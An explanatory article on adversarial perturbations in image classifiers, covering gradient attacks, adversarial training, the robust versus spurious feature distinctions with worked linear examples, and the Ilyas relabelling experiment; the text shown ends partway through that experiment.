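# Do adversarial perturbations point along non-robust or spurious features, and what follows for training against them?

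## What are adversarial perturbations, non-robust features and spurious features?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model err. Most research on these perturbations concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a photograph and return a label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the standard example, in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first. Researchers call the second picture an adversarial example.

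Such attacks are older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists precursors from 1988 and attacks on spam filters from 2004. Interest grew quickly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that, for every network and image they tried, they could find a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. Adversarial perturbations matter for security, and they may also reveal which patterns in an image a network relies on, and perhaps which of those it would do better without.

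### From a gradient to a perturbation

A classifier has many adjustable numbers, called its parameters $\theta$. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ gives a number that falls as the classifier assigns higher probability to $y$. Standard training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on unaltered images. It computes each adjustment from the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$, which lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases.

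An attacker runs the same calculation but holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one slope per pixel value, positive where brightening the pixel raises the loss and negative where darkening it does. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The adversarial direction is the direction in which an attack moves that point.

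The attack also needs a limit, because otherwise it could replace the whole picture. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, measured in a chosen norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, every pixel value may move by up to 8 levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

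Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step is often enough:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Each pixel value moves up or down by the full $\varepsilon$, depending on the sign of its slope. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%.

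Their explanation for why such small changes matter is mostly arithmetic. Take a linear score $w^\top x$ over $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Moving each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$, even though no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Random noise changes the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. If the weights are all of equal size, randomly signed changes of size $\varepsilon$ typically shift the score by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which for 150,528 pixel values is nearly 400 times smaller. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that about half of the digits were still classified correctly under noise so heavy that they were hardly readable, while none were under adversarial perturbations with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard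 deviation.

One step relies on the slopes at the original image, and these change as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

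Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any pixel value more than $\varepsilon$ from its original to the nearest allowed value. (The attack increases the loss, but is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss.) Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

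The attacks described so far accept any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label $t$ by lowering $L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation, instead of raising the loss on the true label. Szegedy and colleagues used a targeted attack to search for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that produced a chosen label, and made a network classify a set of unrelated photographs as "ostrich". The relabelling experiments also use targeted attacks to make their images, then train a new network on those images, each labelled with its target.

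Perturbations computed for one network often cause errors in another, which is called transferability. In an early test by Szegedy and colleagues, perturbations made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a network with two layers of 100 units to misclassify 20.3% of the digits. Random noise of larger average size caused no errors in that network. Transfer was weaker in the opposite direction, at 6.6%. Perturbations also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, which suggests that the accidents of one training run don't fully explain the phenomenon.

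### Training against attacks

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled images and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner problem is the attack, which looks for the perturbation that most increases the loss. The outer problem is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, the training program takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD on each, updates the parameters using the perturbed images and their correct labels, and repeats. The attack has to run again each time because the update changes the network.

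Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed images, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack and budget. In 2017, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With adversarial training at a budget of 8 brightness levels, its clean accuracy was 87.3% and its robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 45.8%. In 2025, NIST still counted adversarial training among the most promising defences, but noted that it reduces accuracy and called for more research on mitigation.

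### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations change patterns that really do predict the label. To make this precise, they took a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For example, $f$ could measure how furry an image looks.

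A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

If the task is to tell dogs from frogs, furriness qualifies easily.

A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst change within the budget, made separately to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

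The infimum is the lowest value an attacker can force, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes to $x$. The outline of a dog's ears is a plausible example of a robust feature, since shifting each pixel by a few brightness levels doesn't move it.

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can turn its correlation with the label negative:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

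A grain in the image only a couple of brightness levels deep would be a candidate.

A toy example shows how a faint pattern can strongly predict the label. Suppose two classes are equally common, and every image in the first contains a fixed pattern that moves each pixel value up or down by 2 levels. Images in the second class contain the reverse pattern. Everything else is independent noise with a standard deviation of 51 levels, which hides the pattern. A feature that adds up all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-sized image, with signs that match the pattern, still has a correlation of about 0.91 with the label, because summing averages out the noise but preserves the pattern. Now let an attacker move each value by up to $\varepsilon$ levels, ignoring the limits at black and white. The attacker can reduce the correlation to $0.91 \times (1 - \varepsilon/2)$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it is still about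 0.45, so the feature is robust to that attack. At $\varepsilon = 4$ it is −0.91, so the feature predicts the wrong class as strongly as it predicted the right one before the attack.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation budget and the norm. Its usefulness does not depend on either, and standard training responds only to usefulness. Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks therefore learn non-robust features along with robust ones, that attacks work by flipping the non-robust ones, and that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar features. The formal definition also admits some contrived cases that they did not intend. They allowed for adversarial bugs as well, which are attacks that exploit a quirk of one trained model without altering any predictive feature of the data.

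### Core and spurious features

A non-robust feature need not be spurious, though the name makes it sound bad and so invites the confusion. A feature that breaks under attack may still hold up under other kinds of change, as Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* before testing this on medical images.

The usual example of a spurious feature is the colour of the ground in photographs of cows and camels. Cows tend to appear on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier trained on these photographs can do well by checking the ground, but then fails on a cow at the beach. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) finds that machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. It identifies four standards in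 the literature: whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a human would use it, and whether using it does harm. These standards can disagree with the causal definition. For example, tides and moonlight both follow the phase of the moon, so the brightness of the night predicts the tidal range quite reliably, although neither causes the other.

For the comparison with robustness, generalisation is the standard that matters. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings where the task is the same. A core feature defines the class and keeps predicting it when the setting changes. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a compact formal version. They split the input into two parts, $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and require that

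$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}$$

where $\perp$ means statistical independence. During training, then, the grass adds information about the label beyond what the animal itself provides. In deployment it adds none.

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) instead defines core and spurious features by their relation to the object. Core features are always part of the object, while spurious features only tend to appear with it, like fingers in pictures of plasters. The two tests will usually agree, but the test by change of setting has the advantage that we can run it. In the Waterbirds dataset, described in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear against water. Only half do in the test set,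 so a classifier that relies on the water will be less accurate there.

Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the settings in which the classifier is meant to work. A classifier that is only shown cows on pasture loses no accuracy by relying on the grass, so someone has to decide which other settings count before calling the grass spurious.

### Why the two distinctions are independent

A feature is robust if it still predicts the label after the worst small change to each image, with the population of images held fixed. It is spurious if its link to the label can fail when the population changes, even if no individual image is edited. A feature can be non-robust, spurious, both or neither.

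| | Core | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | An animal's shape | A large background, such as sea or grass |
| Non-robust | Fine fur texture, possibly | A scanner's faint noise pattern |

A dog's shape is clearly a robust feature and not a spurious one. Changing the pixels by a few brightness levels doesn't alter the shape, and neither does a change of background, such as a beach.

A large background, such as a lake or forest, is just as hard to alter within a small perturbation budget, but it predicts the class poorly when the animals appear in other settings. Networks still use backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports better-than-trivial accuracy from the background alone, and up to 87.5% of images were misclassified when their backgrounds were replaced with adversarially chosen ones. Replacing the whole background far exceeds the budgets discussed here. Singla and Feizi provide more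 direct evidence. They took the five most important internal features of an adversarially trained network for each of 232 classes, and human annotators judged 160 of the resulting 1,160 class-feature pairs spurious. Being useful to an adversarially trained network is only a rough proxy for being robust in the formal sense, but the result suggests that not all robust features are core features.

Scanner noise belongs in the opposite corner of the table, as a feature that is both spurious and non-robust. Each scanner model leaves traces that are unrelated to the content of the image, and *Forensic Scanner Identification Using Machine Learning* (2020) describes earlier methods that identify the model from its noise pattern. If one hospital sees sicker patients, its scanner's noise will predict illness there and nowhere else. This is a practical worry in medicine. *Image-encoded biological and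 non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* reports networks that identified, with 85% accuracy, which of 41 sites had produced a brain scan, and *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* cites a hip-fracture detector that benefited from information about the scanner model. Neither result shows that the signal was non-robust. Scanner noise is classed as non-robust here because it is faint, as in the toy case above. Other traces of a hospital are easy to see. The network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* identified hospital systems partly from the metal markers and side labels on chest X-rays, which are probably robust as well as spurious.

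The fur cell is the least certain. The fine grain of a coat goes wherever the animal goes, so it is a core feature. If a small perturbation can overwrite it, it is also non-robust. Whether real networks get much of their accuracy from features like this is an important empirical question.

### Three claims

One argument for training a network against adversarial attacks is that the attacks expose unreliable patterns it has wrongly learned to rely on, so the training should leave it with better ones. This argument depends on three separate claims.

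1. Adversarial directions align with features that predict the label.
2. Those features are spurious.
3. Training against adversarial directions removes a model's reliance on spurious features.

Each can be true while the next is false. Attacks might align with predictive features that are like the fur texture, in which case training against them discards sound evidence. Or the exploited features might all be like the scanner noise, and adversarial training might still fail to help, because a network that can no longer use the noise may rely more on a large background that no small perturbation can disturb. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarially trained classifiers relied on backgrounds more than standardly trained ones.

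## Why would an attack point along features that predict the label?

The adversarial direction is easy to work out for a linear classifier, although no simple formula gives it for a deep network. A linear classifier computes a score $w^\top x$ and predicts $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The usual losses fall as $y\,w^\top x$ rises, where $y$ is the true label, so the strongest attack under an $\ell_2$ budget moves the input along $-y\,w$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the strongest attack adds $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(-y\,w)$ to the input. The adversarial direction therefore depends on the weights learned in training.

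The first step of training suggests an answer. Starting from $w = 0$, gradient descent moves the weights along the average of $y\,x$. If the classes are equally common, this average is half the difference between the mean input of class $+1$ and the mean input of class $-1$. If training stops here, an $\ell_2$ attack pushes each input in the direction from its own class's mean to the other's. Later steps change the weights, and a few small models show how much the attack's direction can then differ from this one.

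### A thousand weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proposed a model with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the inputs are

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

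With $p = 0.95$, $d = 1{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the first feature predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. Each of the others is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. The sign of any one of these weak features predicts the label correctly only 54% of the time.

The average of the weak features still has mean $0.1y$, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.032$, so the mean lies 3.16 standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The sign of the average therefore predicts the label correctly 99.9% of the time. This is more accurate than the strong feature, so a classifier trained only for accuracy will rely heavily on the weak ones.

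If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2, the best attack on the averaging classifier subtracts $0.2y$ from every weak feature. This moves the mean of the average from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, and accuracy falls from 99.9% to 0.1%.

The two class means differ by exactly 0.2 in every weak feature, so on those features the attack points along the difference between the means and has the same length. After the attack, the weak features of a $+1$ example have the same distribution as those of an unperturbed $-1$ example, so no classifier can tell the two apart from these features alone.

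That last fact is the basis of a theorem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on this distribution has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$. (Here $\delta$ is an error rate and not a perturbation.) With $p = 0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

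In the proof, the attack makes common examples of one class look like rare examples of the other. In 5% of examples the strong feature is wrong and only the weak ones point to the right label. A classifier with an overall error rate of $\delta$ can err on at most $\delta/0.05 = 20\delta$ of these. Flipping the weak features of an example whose strong feature is right makes it look just like a member of that 5% from the opposite class. If the classifier labels the real members correctly, it must get the attacked example wrong, so it is right on such attacked examples at most $20\delta$ of the time. They make up 95% of the data, so they add at most $0.95 \times 20\delta = 19\delta$ to accuracy under attack. The other attacked examples cannot raise this bound, because getting them right lowers clean accuracy by more than it raises accuracy under attack.

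More data would not help. The best possible classifier for this distribution combines all 1,001 features and reaches 99.97% accuracy, but by the theorem its robust accuracy is at most about 0.6%. Adversarial training in this model leads to a classifier that uses only the strong feature and gets 95% with or without the attack. Attacks in this model also transfer between classifiers, since every accurate classifier has to use the weak features.

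All this follows from assumptions about the data that real images may not satisfy. As a check, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, and training on more of these pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness. They noted that with limited data, some of these weights could come from noise.

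### Directions with little variation

The weak features above are all equally noisy. Ilyas and colleagues studied a model in which the noise can differ between directions and can be correlated. Inputs of the two classes come from normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance matrix:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu, \Sigma)$$

The most accurate classifier predicts the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Its weight vector is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and its gradient points in the same direction. When the coordinates are independent, the weight on coordinate $i$ is $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, the shift between the classes divided by the variance. The gradient therefore has larger components along predictive directions in which the data vary little.

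For example, let the means be $\pm(1, 1)$ and the variances 4 and 1. The class means differ by the same amount in both coordinates, but the classifier's weights are 0.25 and 1. An $\ell_2$ attack therefore moves the second coordinate four times as far as the first, in a direction 31° away from the line between the class means. The larger weight is justified because a shift of a given length is stronger evidence of the class in the coordinate where the data vary less.

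The optimal classifier's weights always align at least partly with the class difference. Their inner product with $\mu$ is $\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which is always positive, so the angle between the weights and $\mu$ is less than 90°. The angle can come very close to 90° if the variances differ enough.

Ilyas and colleagues expressed the vulnerability as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker's budget uses ordinary straight-line distance, while the fitted model measures a change relative to the spread of the data in that direction (the Mahalanobis distance). In their Theorem 1 the attacker has no hard budget but pays a penalty for the size of the perturbation, set by a constant $C$. The extra loss from the attack is

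$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} - \mathcal{L} = \text{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $d$ the number of dimensions. The constant has to be large enough that moving forever does not pay. If the total variance is fixed, the extra loss is smallest when the variance is equal in every direction.

Take $C = 2$ and variances of 4 and 1. The attacker's best move multiplies each input's deviation from its class mean by $1 + 1/(C\sigma_i^2 - 1)$. This factor is $8/7$ in the wide direction and 2 in the narrow one, so the extra loss is

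$$(8/7)^2 + 2^2 - 2 \approx 3.31$$

The narrow direction accounts for 3 of the 3.31 in extra loss. If the same total variance is split evenly, with 2.5 in each direction, both factors are 1.25 and the extra loss is $2 \times 1.25^2 - 2 \approx 1.13$.

Theorem 1 explains why directions of low variance are vulnerable, but it gives no reason to think that they predict the label. Its loss measures how unlikely an input is under its own class, and the attacker raises it by pushing the input away from that class's mean, in whatever direction it already deviates. The formula for the extra loss doesn't contain $\mu$, so a low-variance direction contributes just as much when the two classes don't differ along it. The link to the label comes from the classifier's weights, $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which are zero for any independent coordinate whose mean is the same in both classes.

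### Measuring the fragility of a linear feature

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for non-robust features in real images and found a formula that makes the search easier. He considered linear features, scaled to have variance one as the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues require:

$$f(x) = \frac{a^\top x}{\|a\|_\Sigma}, \qquad \|a\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}$$

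Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the inputs, with both classes pooled and the overall mean set to zero. Because $f$ is linear, a perturbation $\delta$ just adds $a^\top\delta/\|a\|_\Sigma$ to it, whatever the input was. The feature's correlation with the label under attack therefore splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{y\,a^\top\delta}{\|a\|_\Sigma}\Big]$$

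The label drops out of the last term, since the attacker can reverse $\delta$ at no cost. The lowest value that $a^\top\delta$ can reach within the budget is $-\varepsilon\|a\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. For an $\ell_2$ budget the dual norm is the ordinary length of $a$, and for an $\ell_\infty$ budget it is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]}_{\text{correlation with the label}} - \; \varepsilon\underbrace{\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}}_{\text{fragility}}$$

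The first term depends on the label and the second does not. A useful linear feature is non-robust when the second term is larger than the first. Applied to the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, the formula gives these values:

| Feature | Correlation | Loss under attack | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| One weak feature | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
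| Average of 1,000 weak features | 0.95 | 1.91 | −0.95 |

Averaging raises the correlation and the fragility by the same factor, about 9.6. The average is non-robust because its ingredients are.

Goh then applied the formula to photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. His features were the singular vectors of the data, which are patterns ordered by how much the images vary along them. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the robustness of each pattern is the amount of variation along it. The fine-grained patterns were both less robust and less useful than the coarse ones, so no single pattern was useful but fragile, and Goh had to combine patterns to build such features. One method was to add up all the patterns below a threshold of robustness, each with the sign that matches the label. This is the averaging classifier of Tsipras and colleagues again, made from real images, and Goh thought it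 closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

### Useful features with a useless part

Goh's other method revealed a flaw in the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. He mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, and the mixture also met the definition.

Let $x_1 = y$, which predicts the label perfectly, and let $x_2$ be independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature $x_1 + 20x_2$ has a correlation of 0.98 with the label, because its noise term has a standard deviation of only 0.2. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, an attacker can lower this correlation by 1.96, to −0.98, by moving $x_2$ by about 0.1 and $x_1$ by 0.005. The same budget would leave $x_1$ alone with a correlation of 0.9. The mixture is by definition a useful, non-robust feature, but all of its usefulness comes from $x_1$, which is robust, and nearly all of its fragility comes from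 $x_2$, which doesn't predict the label.

If the features that networks learn are like this mixture, attacks flip a function that correlates with the label by changing only the part that carries no information about the label. This would qualify the claim that attacks align with predictive features.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that their definition allows such mixtures but argued that their experiments rule them out as the explanation. They relied on the fixed-target dataset, in which attacks push each image towards a wrong class determined by its original class, and the image is then relabelled as that wrong class. In the example above, the attack would make $x_2$ agree with the new label, but $x_1$ would still strongly indicate the old one. A new classifier trained on these data would learn to associate $x_1$ with the wrong class.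 It would do badly on ordinary test inputs, where $x_2$ is only faint noise. The group's classifiers did generalise to ordinary images, so the perturbations must have carried some useful information. The reply is reasonable, but it does not fix the definition, and both sides agreed that a better one was still needed.

An earlier explanation of adversarial examples also involved mixtures of this kind. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) compared a linear classifier with one that assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean, and whose weights therefore lie along the difference between the class means. They showed that the strength of the adversarial examples depends on the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors. A classifier can tilt its boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary, and this can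 make the attacks arbitrarily strong without affecting its accuracy. For example, the classifier that predicts the sign of $x_1 + 20x_2$ errs on fewer than one clean input in a million, but an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.1 fools it almost every time.

The optimal classifier in the Gaussian model would give $x_2$ no weight, but one trained on limited data might give it some. A small accidental correlation between $x_2$ and the label is enough to produce this, and the weight would cause errors on hardly any clean examples. Tanay and Griffin therefore attributed the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting. They trained linear support vector machines (a standard type of linear classifier) with different levels of regularisation, which penalises large weights. The weights approached the difference between the class means when regularisation was strong, but weakening it tilted the boundary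 and made the attacks much stronger.

Tanay and Griffin also objected to Goodfellow and colleagues' argument from the number of pixels, because the score of an ordinary image grows with that number just as the effect of a perturbation does. When they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the perturbations needed to fool the classifier looked much the same. On these digits the weights resembled an average 3 minus an average 7, and the perturbations were plainly visible. By their account, a well-regularised linear classifier does have attacks that point from one class towards the other, but these are weak, and the imperceptible attacks on deep networks need another explanation. The example of the thousand weak features shows that this view does not hold in general, because the attack there runs exactly along the class difference among the weak features and is still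 small compared with their noise.

### Two meanings of "points along"

Even when a classifier is optimal and every weight is there for a good reason, an attack can move parts of the input that say nothing about the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave a simple example. One sensor picks up a brain signal together with a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor picks up only the disturbance. With the label as the signal, this becomes

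$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Suppose $n$ is normal noise with standard deviation 10. Then $x_1$ alone gives about 54% accuracy, and $x_2$ alone gives 50%, the same as guessing. But $x_1 - x_2$ equals $y$ exactly, so the best linear classifier has weights $(1, -1)$, and an attack moves the two coordinates by the same amount in opposite directions. A shift of just over 0.5 in each coordinate, much smaller than the noise, is enough to flip the prediction.

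This attack points along a feature that predicts the label if a feature is a function of the whole input, as in the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. The attack reverses $x_1 - x_2$, which predicts the label perfectly. But the individual coordinates it changes do not all predict the label, because half of the attack goes into $x_2$, which is independent of $y$. The attack also does not follow the difference between the class means, which lies entirely in $x_1$.

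Changing $x_2$ still helps the attack. If both coordinates are pushed by 1, the input becomes $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = n + y$, which is identical to an example of the opposite class with noise $n + y$ instead of $n$. The noise typically has a size of about 10, so a change of 1 leaves the input looking like an ordinary member of that class. The attack achieves this partly by changing a coordinate that doesn't predict the label on its own.

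An attack can even move an uninformative coordinate more than an informative one. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated and the optimal weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, the second has 0.04, and together they reach 0.92. An $\ell_2$ attack on this classifier would move the second channel twice as far as the first.

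Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the general formula. A suppressor is a variable that is independent of the label but helps prediction by cancelling noise elsewhere. If the noise in the two channels has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the weights of the optimal classifier satisfy

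$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

Even the best possible classifier gives the suppressor weight whenever its noise is correlated with the informative channel's, and gives it more weight than the informative channel if the suppressor's noise is weak enough. The problem extends beyond linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that common methods of explaining a model's decisions also credit suppressors with importance. A picture of an adversarial perturbation can mislead in the same way, because the pixels that change most need not be the ones that differ between the classes.

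Haufe and colleagues proposed correcting a linear model's weights by multiplying them by the covariance of the data. In the Gaussian model, this turns $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ into a multiple of $\mu$, the difference between the classes. Attacks follow the weights, so a perturbation would need the same correction before we could read the class difference from it.

It is also possible to ask whether an attack could leave the predictive feature alone altogether. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, studied a linear classifier with weights $\hat w$ in a world where the true label depends on $w_\star^\top x$. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction but leaves $w_\star^\top x$ exactly as it was. The perturbation must then be at right angles to $w_\star$, and it can only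 exploit $\hat w_\perp$, the part of the classifier's weights that is at right angles to $w_\star$ as well. For an $\ell_2$ budget, a consistent attack on $x$ exists if and only if

$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_\perp\|_2 \ge |\hat w^\top x|$$

If the classifier has learned the true direction perfectly, $\hat w_\perp$ is zero and every successful attack has to change the predictive feature. In high dimensions, a small error is enough to make this false. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction and a typical length of 1, and the classifier's weights are 8° from the true direction, a correlation of 0.99. The classifier's clean accuracy is then about 95.5%. With a perturbation budget of 0.1 and 1,000 dimensions, the formula of Vilucchio and colleagues gives a consistent attack on 34% of inputs. The share rises to 84% with 10,000 dimensions and approaches 100%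 as the dimension grows.

These attacks exist, but the usual attack method would not normally produce them. An unrestricted $\ell_2$ attack on the same classifier moves along $\hat w$, so about 98% of its squared length lies along the true direction, and in 1,000 dimensions it succeeds on 99.8% of inputs. The same classifier can therefore have some attacks that change the predictive feature and others that don't, and which ones an attacker finds depends on the search method.

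## Can a model learn the real task from adversarial perturbations alone?

In linear models, an attack can align with features that predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues tested indirectly whether the same is true of deep networks. If a perturbation towards "cat" contains patterns that real cats share, a network should be able to learn about cats from it, even when the underlying image shows something else.

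### The relabelling experiment

The experiment has five steps.

1. Train a network on the original images and labels. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 50 layers.
2. Choose a target class for each training image and run a targeted PGD attack, so that the first network classifies the image as the target.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and their new labels.
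5. Test the new network on ordinary images with correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, the attack took 100 steps and could change each image by at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.5 is about 2.3 brightness levels per pixel value, which a person can hardly see. Nearly all the labels in the new training set therefore look wrong to a person, who might see the label "ship" on a photograph that plainly shows a dog.

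There are two versions of the altered training set. In the random-target dataset, a random draw picks the target class. In the fixed-target dataset, the target is always the class that follows the true one in the list. The group made both versions from CIFAR-10 and from Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. The new networks then had these accuracies on ordinary test images:

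| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target dataset | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target dataset | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10, so the networks learned a good deal about the true classes. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers put together, the random-target network got 55% and the fixed-target network got 44%, so tuning to one test set does not explain the result.

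The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories that make up the nine classes. If the test images keep these proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time, not far below 64.4%. The altered training sets wouldn't teach a network to do this, since most of their labels are not "dog". But the scores would still depend mostly on how well the network classifies dog images.

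### Why fixed targets are the stronger test

In the random-target dataset, labels are drawn at random and have no relation to what the images show, so the perturbations are all a model can learn from. The draw can pick an image's own class, so about one image in ten keeps its correct label by chance.

The fixed-target dataset adds an obstacle, because what a picture shows now predicts the wrong class. Each training picture is perturbed towards the next class in CIFAR-10's list and given that class's label, so dogs are labelled "frog" and frogs are labelled "horse". When the new network is tested on an ordinary frog, the robust features point to "horse" and the non-robust ones to "frog". A network that relied on visible shapes would therefore do worse than guessing.

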